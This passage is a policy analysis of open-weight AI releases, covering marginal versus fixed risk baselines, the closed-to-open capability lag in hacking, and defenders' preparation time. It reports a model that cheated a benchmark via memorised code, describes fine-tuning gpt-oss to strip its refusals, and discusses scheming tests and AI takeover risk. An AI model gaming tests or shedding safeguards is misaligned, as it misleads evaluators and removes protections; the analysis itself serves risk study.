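The method gives warning only if somebody repeats it for each model, because the answers go out of date. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. An assessor could not simply reuse the 2024 answers for such a model. The result also depends on the baseline, which may rise with each release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge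 that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Monitoring without restriction

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, gave the US government similar advice in July 2024. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended leaving them unrestricted for the time being and watching closely.

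In its *Recommendations*, NTIA asked the government to keep a list of possible risks, each with early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of responses prepared in advance. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its name for how far open models lag behind closed ones. It argued that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed for a later decision.

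This is release-by-release policy with an alert level, and it would be less vague than a bare promise to stop. But it depends on monitoring, and NTIA said that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also warned that, without better research and monitoring, evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous models.

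For the most part, the government has since neither restricted open models nor built the monitoring. In August 2026 Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a voluntary federal review of advanced models would leave out open ones. The administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. By November officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted those models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

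CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the sort of work NTIA asked for. But the centre, since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A government that leaves open weights unrestricted because it expects early warning of danger needs a larger and more public testing programme than this.

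### What the view predicts

If frequent small releases give real warning, harm from open-weight models should grow gradually. Investigators would find limited attacks, trace them to particular open models and publicise them before the next, more dangerous model was released. A severe attack with no smaller ones before it would be strong evidence against this view. So would a series of small attacks that nobody connected to open models until stronger weights were already public.

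## The case that small steps reassure falsely

Critics think small steps can hide the danger that supporters of frequent releases expect them to reveal early. A developer that judges a new model's safety by comparing it with models already available will often find that it adds little risk, and will publish it. The next developer then compares its own model with a slightly higher baseline. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the baseline can only rise, and every release passes while the total risk climbs.

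The formula for warning time assumes a fixed alert level. If a developer judges each model only by how much it adds to what is already available, the alert level rises with each release, so a larger safety buffer gives no protection. Small steps then make each comparison easier to pass, whereas with a fixed level they make it more likely that some release lands in the alert zone.

### Five releases that all pass

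Suppose that testers can tell two models apart only when their scores differ by about 4 points. By the detectability rule given earlier, this means a standard error of about 1.4 points on each score. Suppose also that open models improve by 2 points with each release, and that each developer compares its model with the one before. Each improvement is too small to count as a difference. After five releases, no comparison has shown a difference, although the total rise is 10 points, two and a half times the smallest difference the tests can detect.

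That is the result if every score equals its true value. With random error, each step has about a one-in-six chance of a measured gap above 4 points, so five releases will probably produce at least one alarm. But a developer that repeats the test after an alarm will get a gap of 4 points or less about five times out of six, and may well dismiss the first result as a fluke.

The same tests work much better if the developer compares each release with the starting model:

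| Release | True rise since the starting model | Chance of detecting a difference from the previous release | Chance of detecting a difference from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 points | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 4 points | 16% | 50% |
| Third | 6 points | 16% | 84% |
| Fourth | 8 points | 16% | 98% |
| Fifth | 10 points | 16% | over 99% |

More precise tests would not necessarily stop small increases from adding up. A developer that measures each step at exactly 2 points may still decide that 2 points is acceptable, and the next four developers may decide the same.

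The argument depends on the steps being small. A developer whose model was 14 points better than anything available would see the difference at once. If monthly releases added up to the same 14 points over a year, each step would be about 1.2 points, and these tests would detect a step that size only about 8% of the time.

### Which world a developer compares with

A developer sees the 10 points if it uses a pre-AI baseline, but only the 2 if it uses a post-AI one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (ICML 2025) reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that post-AI baselines can lead to the ratchet described above. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still finds developers using a mixture of baselines, including human performance.

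Even a correct measurement against a post-AI baseline shows only what this release would change. A developer needs a pre-AI baseline to see how dangerous the world has become since AI arrived.

The fullest treatment of the problem is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. It examines the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. The policies mostly concern models that companies host themselves, but the same reasoning applies to open weights, because publishing the weights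 gives up most safeguards at once.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could erode safety. In a "race to the bottom", one reckless company lowers its standards and the others quickly follow. In the "boiling frog" case, the only one of the two that needs small steps, many companies each accept a small increase in risk and nobody notices the total. They point out that a regulator would hardly let an airline cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do use a relative test, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A post-AI baseline instead takes the most dangerous available model as the standard.

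Raman and colleagues apply the objection to open weights. They accept that comparing a model with its rivals can be useful, but argue that developers must not base an open release on comparisons with earlier ones. They call doing so "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" because nobody can withdraw an open model.

They also think that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. In the five-release example, risk grows only linearly, because each release adds the same 2 points. It would grow exponentially if developers judged each increase as a percentage of the current risk. Fifteen releases that each raised risk by 5% would more than double it. This is one reason to express increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. The paper notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths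 from shark attacks.

Mistakes about rivals make the ratchet worse. Suppose a developer believes that the best open model scores 60, when its true level is 57. The developer publishes its own model at 60 because the release seems to add nothing. The best open model now does score 60, and the next developer will use that as its baseline. Underestimating a rival does no lasting damage, because it only delays a release.

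### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI published both its measurements and its reasons when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, which makes the decision a good test of the ratchet argument. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI asked about the larger of the two models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The High level is fixed, but the answer to the second question depends on what other open models can already do.

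To answer them, OpenAI's researchers trained a model as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of output the trainer wants. They first rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests, until the model almost never refused. They then trained one version to do well at biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

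OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its High capability threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

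The comparison with other open models was closer. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. The exception was a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss scored significantly higher than other open models even before the extra training.

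These results have errors in both directions. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably exaggerated its lead over other open models. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so they may have missed some of what gpt-oss could do and made it look further below High than it was. Some results had margins of error several percentage points wide, about as large as gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek. The baseline also changed while they were working, because two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after the SecureBio analysis had ended.

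OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with available models and by testing it against a fixed capability level. Its researchers gave the comparison more weight than the company had in earlier releases, since OpenAI could do little about misuse after publishing the weights. But the fixed level protects the decision from the ratchet, because gpt-oss would have failed that test if it had reached High, however many rivals were equally capable.

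Neither question covered how capable open models had already become. The researchers recognised this weakness and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They warned that a series of open releases could otherwise reach High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

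### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines applied a narrower standard to Inkling and Inkling-Small, asking whether publishing their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only FAR.AI's work directly addresses the kinds of misuse that a release-by-release policy most needs to detect.

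The testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what people could already do with open models. The company called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation, wide accessibility or ability to handle images and sound would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

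This was a sensible addition, since a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still give more people access to a capability. But the company still based its decision on the post-AI baseline. Part of its stated reasoning was that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength and that defenders were already dealing with them. It did not name a fixed level above which it would have refused to publish.

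Nothing in the company's account suggests that Inkling was dangerous, and the company says that neither model was among the most capable. But the same reasoning would justify releasing a dangerous model once somebody else had published one. The meaning of "comparable to existing open-weight models" also changes over time. In August 2025 it meant comparable to models that could not complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. By the middle of 2026 the open models included one as good at hacking as GLM-5.2.

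### When an equal model is already public

Developers can reasonably reply that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents very little harm and denies everyone else the benefits of using it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar reasons in their 2025 policies for adjusting safeguards to what competitors do. Tse and colleagues also consider the added risk minimal when an open model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

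Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same: bad actors know about the risky model that already exists, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing by using two risky models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

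The first two conditions look easier to meet when both models are open. A criminal who can run one large open model can usually run another, although a famous company's launch might still reach people who had never heard of the earlier model. A developer can also check more easily that the models are equal, by downloading the open rival and testing it, as OpenAI did. The reply is much weaker when the equal model is closed, because attackers would then gain a version that nobody can monitor or switch off.

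The reply works well for a model that is no better than an existing open model. If developers released only such models, open models would never improve and there would be no ratchet. The ratchet comes from slightly better models, which developers approve because the difference seems too small to matter.

Even then, each developer may be right that withholding its own model would achieve little. Suppose that five developers publish the five models in the example, each built independently. If the third withholds its model, the fourth will soon publish a stronger one, so attackers are delayed by only one release interval. But if all five had withheld their models, open models would be 10 points weaker, so the relative test can be right for each firm and still be wrong for the series as a whole.

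A discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* shows how large the gap between the two answers can be. One commenter reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The poster disagreed and imagined three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer drops out. Each developer can therefore claim to add about 3 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total, even though its own project has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

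Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines who would have become fatally ill after exposure at any two. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some legal systems would still hold all five operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

The reasoning becomes more dangerous when a developer counts models that do not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. With open weights, a developer might publish a dangerous model because it believes a rival will do so next month. If the rival had planned to hold back but publishes in response, the first developer has caused the release it used to justify its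 own.

### Holding the comparison still

One remedy is to compare every release with a pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how this might work. It first estimates the risk of a particular kind of attack without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add. A developer that did this for the fifth model in the example would see the full 10-point rise, whatever its rivals had published.

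It gets harder over time to establish what an attacker could do without AI, because defences, criminal methods and ordinary software all change. For measuring capability, a simpler baseline is an old open model, which testers can run alongside each new one because published weights stay available. They would have to apply the latest tools and fine-tuning methods to both models, or they would mistake better testing for a better model.

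A fixed baseline also creates a problem once a dangerous model is public. Every later model of equal strength will look just as dangerous compared with a pre-AI world, even though withholding it would prevent little. Developers could report both figures, such as 2 points more than the best open model and 10 points more than the fixed baseline. The ICML paper calls only for developers to state which baseline they are using, which would at least stop readers from mistaking the smaller number for the larger one.

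A developer might agree to cap the cumulative rise, stopping for a full review when open models are 6 points above the reference, however small the last step was. It could set this cap without knowing exactly what level is dangerous. Car owners similarly have their brakes checked after a set mileage, even though the brakes may not be worn out.

Tse and colleagues propose something close to this. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capability has changed the appropriate threshold for release. But they set no numerical limit on the rise in capability, and a review could raise the threshold as well as lower it. They also recommend lighter checks for open models that are well below the best closed ones in capability, so more capable open models will qualify for them as closed models improve.

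A cap has to apply to the whole series of open models. If each developer counts from its own first release, a newcomer can start at the current level and add another 6 points. Reviewers must also avoid resetting the reference whenever open models reach the cap, because capability would then keep rising, only more slowly.

The third remedy is an absolute threshold with an alert below it, as in the formula for warning time. Suppose the danger threshold is 9 points above the starting model and the developer sets its alert 4 points below the threshold. The third release, at 6 points, is above the alert level, and the fifth would cross the threshold. With perfect tests, the developer gets two release intervals of warning from a series for which the relative test raised no alarm. With the same random error as before, the third release sets off the alert about three times out of four, and the fourth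 almost always does.

This protects best against the ratchet, but it requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues found that work on this question was underdeveloped throughout the industry. Raman and colleagues suggest that the limit for open weights might be halfway to a human expert's ability, and argue that thresholds should be "good, not perfect".

A threshold that looks absolute can also depend on what rivals have released. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model, so a second model of equal ability would never qualify. OpenAI's definition of High has a similar problem because it refers to the "counterfactual" help a model gives to novices. If novices can already get that help from another open model, a developer could argue that its own model gives them nothing extra. Such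 a threshold stays constant only if the developer also fixes the baseline used to measure the extra help or risk.

Some developers' policies also make exceptions based on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues lowered their rating of Google DeepMind's definition of acceptable risk partly because version 3.0 of its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. OpenAI's 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, was stricter. It allowed the company to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it required the company to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

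That last condition makes sense for a hosted model, where OpenAI can keep somewhat stronger filters than a rival. But once a rival's open model has crossed the threshold, a developer of open weights can only publish its own model or withhold it. An absolute threshold therefore protects the public only if every developer able to reach it stops there, either by choice or because a government requires it.

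## The case that warning comes from closed models first

Open-weight developers may not all stop in time, which is a reason to look to closed models for warning. Closed models have consistently been the best at hacking in AISI's tests since 2023. Their developers, and the officials who test them, can study a dangerous capability while it is still behind an API. If an open-weight model matches that capability some months later, the closed model will have given warning, and the open-closed lag determines how long people had to act on it.

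Supporters of this view want hospitals, software companies and governments to be ready for the first dangerous open release. They don't expect to know beforehand which release that will be.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

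Toner argues that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Performance that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep a capability away from everyone permanently, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, would have to police ever smaller computers. Toner expects this to be intrusive and ineffective. She thinks governments should aim to delay the spread of such capabilities and use the time well.

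For computer security, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, using the best closed models to build protective tools, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures need no AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

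The buffer lasts longer if developers keep their strongest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, as has usually happened. It can also begin earlier if people get better at forecasting particular dangers, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps volunteers with the steps of making a bioweapon. According to Toner, one buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

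The gap between closed and open models replaces the safety buffer in the formula for warning time. Nobody chooses the size of this gap, and it lasts only while closed developers stay ahead.

AISI also treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, attackers could download a comparable model, GLM-5.3.

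### When an open release does more harm than good

A closed model can show what open models will soon do, but someone still has to judge whether that would be bad enough to oppose. Anthropic said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, an AI safety researcher tried in a forum post to quantify what would happen if models that could help amateurs make bioweapons became available as open weights.

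The estimate was about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world that has good safeguards on closed models and no such open ones. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the researcher takes to have killed 30 million people. The researcher puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the total requires an increase about three times as large, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. The researcher calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

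If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the researcher doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. The researcher still concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. They put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and think open models reduce it, because outside scientists can retrain and examine the models and the public learns what AI can do. The researcher would not campaign for these releases, and advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them.

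The conclusion depends heavily on the 30% and on how much open weights help safety research. The researcher accepts that it would be weaker if companies gave outside scientists better access to closed models. A commenter objected that safety researchers had worked mostly with small open models and had barely used the largest ones. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without losing much of the benefit to safety research.

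The researcher thinks open release would probably become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help. Someone who accepts this argument should watch closed models for those abilities. But a reader who thinks AI takeover is unlikely should set the danger threshold much lower, at the ability to help amateur bioterrorists, and would have had to start preparing when Anthropic published its doubts about Opus 4.

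### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI has done so twice with its general index, the ECI, and also with its Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Most of these test how well a model builds exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reports the Cyber ECI result. AISI used its own cyber tests, and a group of analysts on an online forum compared 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and uses a general index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

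| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average for leading open models | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests of new open models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
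| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ECI, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Forum analysts | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysts | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, for Amazon Ergo (American) | 175 days at release |

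Even the two general indexes disagree. The gap between the best Chinese and American open models on Raschka's index is about as long as Epoch's whole estimate. The shorter figure matters for public safety, because an attacker can download either model.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks testers use. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test of GLM-5.2. On short tasks, each covering a specific skill, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it has few simulated networks to test on. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

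The measured lag behind closed models depends even more on whether a test covers finding flaws or exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so this test alone would suggest no lag. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

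GLM-5.3 came much closer to the older Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. For this skill, the open model roughly matched Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it, but was still well behind the best closed model at the time.

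More realistic tasks can show a bigger gap. *php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes giving five models a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, the software behind a large share of websites, and asking them to adapt it to a realistic server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the first step. This is one task, but it suggests that Kimi's lag of about two months on a general index is a poor guide to how far it lags in hacking.

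Another test in November found a smaller difference. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21.

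The difference between public and private benchmarks probably has another cause. Open-weight developers may train more on tasks that resemble the public tests, or fail to remove the answers from their training data. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so this result alone doesn't show that the true lag is longer.

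Private benchmarks may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and small faults in the hosting can lower the scores. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it did not adapt its methods to get their best performance. Defenders should plan around the shorter estimates, since preparing too late would harm them much more than preparing too early.

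Random error also makes the lag uncertain. Epoch gives the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), which came out eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days later. Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated to some extent, so the lag is less uncertain than this suggests, but a change from three months to four is still not good evidence of a trend.

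### How a lag can mislead

All these estimates look back from an open model to measure how much earlier a closed model first did as well. Defenders need to know when an open model will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. Until then, the average leaves out the capabilities that open models have not yet matched.

AISI's 2025 figure for the lag between closed and open models was 6 to 10 months. A hospital security team using that figure when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have expected an open equivalent between October and the following February. But GLM-5.3's weights were already public in September. AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

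Looking back, Epoch's May estimate put open models four months behind closed models. Looking ahead, the lag was longer, because open models were 8 points below the best closed models and, at 14 points a year, would need about seven months to gain those points. The seven-month figure assumes steady growth, but GLM-5.3 shows that this assumption is unsafe. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" in the later stages of training. A jump like this in an open model can remove months of expected preparation time at once.

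The lag also grows each day after an open model comes out, until a stronger one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in 29 days because no stronger open model came out. A lag measured on release day therefore makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

Toner raises the worse possibility that someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would not require anyone to release new weights, and closed models might not have shown the same ability first.

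Defenders can also prepare only for capabilities that closed developers look for and disclose. Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that it was caused mainly by an internal research model that the company had never released. AISI warns that its cyber results don't apply to other capabilities, so defenders can't use a short lag in hacking to predict when an open model will help with biology. If open models take the lead in some skill, as GLM-5.3 narrowly did on CyberGym, defenders get no warning from closed models.

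Some attackers face a longer lag than the measured one. Well-funded groups can use the largest open models at once, but the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which puts the model beyond most lone criminals unless they rent the hardware. An amateur with a home computer may have to wait for a smaller model to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year.

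### Whether defenders can finish in time

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a simple way to calculate the chance that defenders finish preparing in time. It assumes that a developer gives its model to selected defenders and publishes the weights after a fixed window, τ, while a skilled adversary tries to get a substitute by stealing the weights, building a model or downloading a rival's. The window gives defenders a head start only if they put their protections in place before the adversary gets a substitute and before the public release.

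Commey assumes that both waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long the wait has already been. Defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, so their average time is 1/μ, and the adversary succeeds at a rate of λ. At any moment *t*, the probability density for the defenders finishing is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment in the window gives

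chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the adversary if the developer never publishes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey uses an illustrative λ of 0.95 a year, which means an adversary takes about 13 months on average. The table applies this value to windows of two weeks (about the delay KrASIA reported for GLM-5.3) and of four and seven months (the ends of AISI's range).

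| Average time to deploy | Two weeks | Four months | Seven months | No planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7% | 42% | 56% | 68% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's example) | 9% | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| One month | 36% | 91% | 93% | 93% |

Faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer window. Defenders who take six months on average have a 42% chance of deploying in time with a four-month window, and never publishing would raise that only to 68%. Cutting their average to one month would raise it to 91% with the same four-month window.

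A fast adversary can also make the length of the window almost irrelevant. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and the adversary takes three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would also succeed only about 11% of the time.

The substitute for a closed model may well be somebody else's open release. If a substitute took five months on average, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview, λ would be 2.4 a year. Even if the closed developer never published its weights, defenders who need six months would then succeed 45% of the time, and those who need one month 83% of the time. Commey cautions that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time an adversary needs. A state might steal a model sooner, and a small gang might be unable to run an open one.

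The exponential assumption overstates how much short windows help, because it implies that some defenders finish deploying a fix almost immediately. Real organisations have to test a fix before they install it. If every deployment took exactly six months, neither a two-week nor a four-month window would protect anyone.

The formula also describes a single defender, whereas an attacker can choose among many. Suppose a hundred hospitals have four months to finish, each needs one month on average, and they finish independently. Even if no adversary finds a substitute in that time, each hospital has a 98% chance of finishing, but there is only a 16% chance that all of them do. The rest of the buffer has to be used to limit the damage when an attacker finds the hospitals that are late.

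There is little evidence on how quickly defenders deploy fixes. The figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing does not measure repairs. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for flaws found with AI, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed them. Published fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each.

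### Whom a restriction delays

A developer that withholds a model also keeps it from defenders who were not selected for access. Commey shows that restriction gives skilled adversaries an advantage in access over ordinary defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. In the paper's example, defenders take about 17 months on average to find a substitute and adversaries about 13. After a year, 61% of adversaries would have one but only 50% of defenders. Immediate publication would have given the capability to the 50% of defenders and 39% of adversaries who still lacked it.

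This does not show that publication is better. Casual criminals have hardly any substitutes, so an open release gives them almost the whole benefit of the model. The comparison also reverses if defenders would otherwise get the capability sooner than adversaries. If defenders would wait eight months on average and adversaries five years, publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

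Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and open release with minimal safeguards in the rest. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent restriction was best in 32.3% of cases. Nobody has measured the rates that determine which policy is best, including how fast skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders get substitutes.

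A closed developer can reduce the harm to defenders without publishing its model's weights. Commey suggests giving hospitals and national response teams a vetted model that they run themselves, or offering an emergency mode in which a hosted model accepts real attack code from identified responders. Either would have helped Hugging Face investigate its breach.

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions whether the delay was worth much. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked as open weights in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept to that view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. However, selected defenders had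 spent about five months using Mythos Preview to find and report flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, so a useful delay would also have produced a quiet first month.

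## How large capability steps have been and how often models ship

A release-by-release policy can work only if ordinary steps in capability are small enough for people to see danger approaching. Nearly all steps have been small on measures of general capability, but several recent steps in hacking have been large, including one by an open-weight model.

### The record for general capability

Epoch AI's 2026 table of the models that have held the highest ECI score runs from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. The record rose 22 times in those three years, and 20 of the steps were under 4 points. The other two, of about 6 points each, came with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The median model held the record for about seven weeks.

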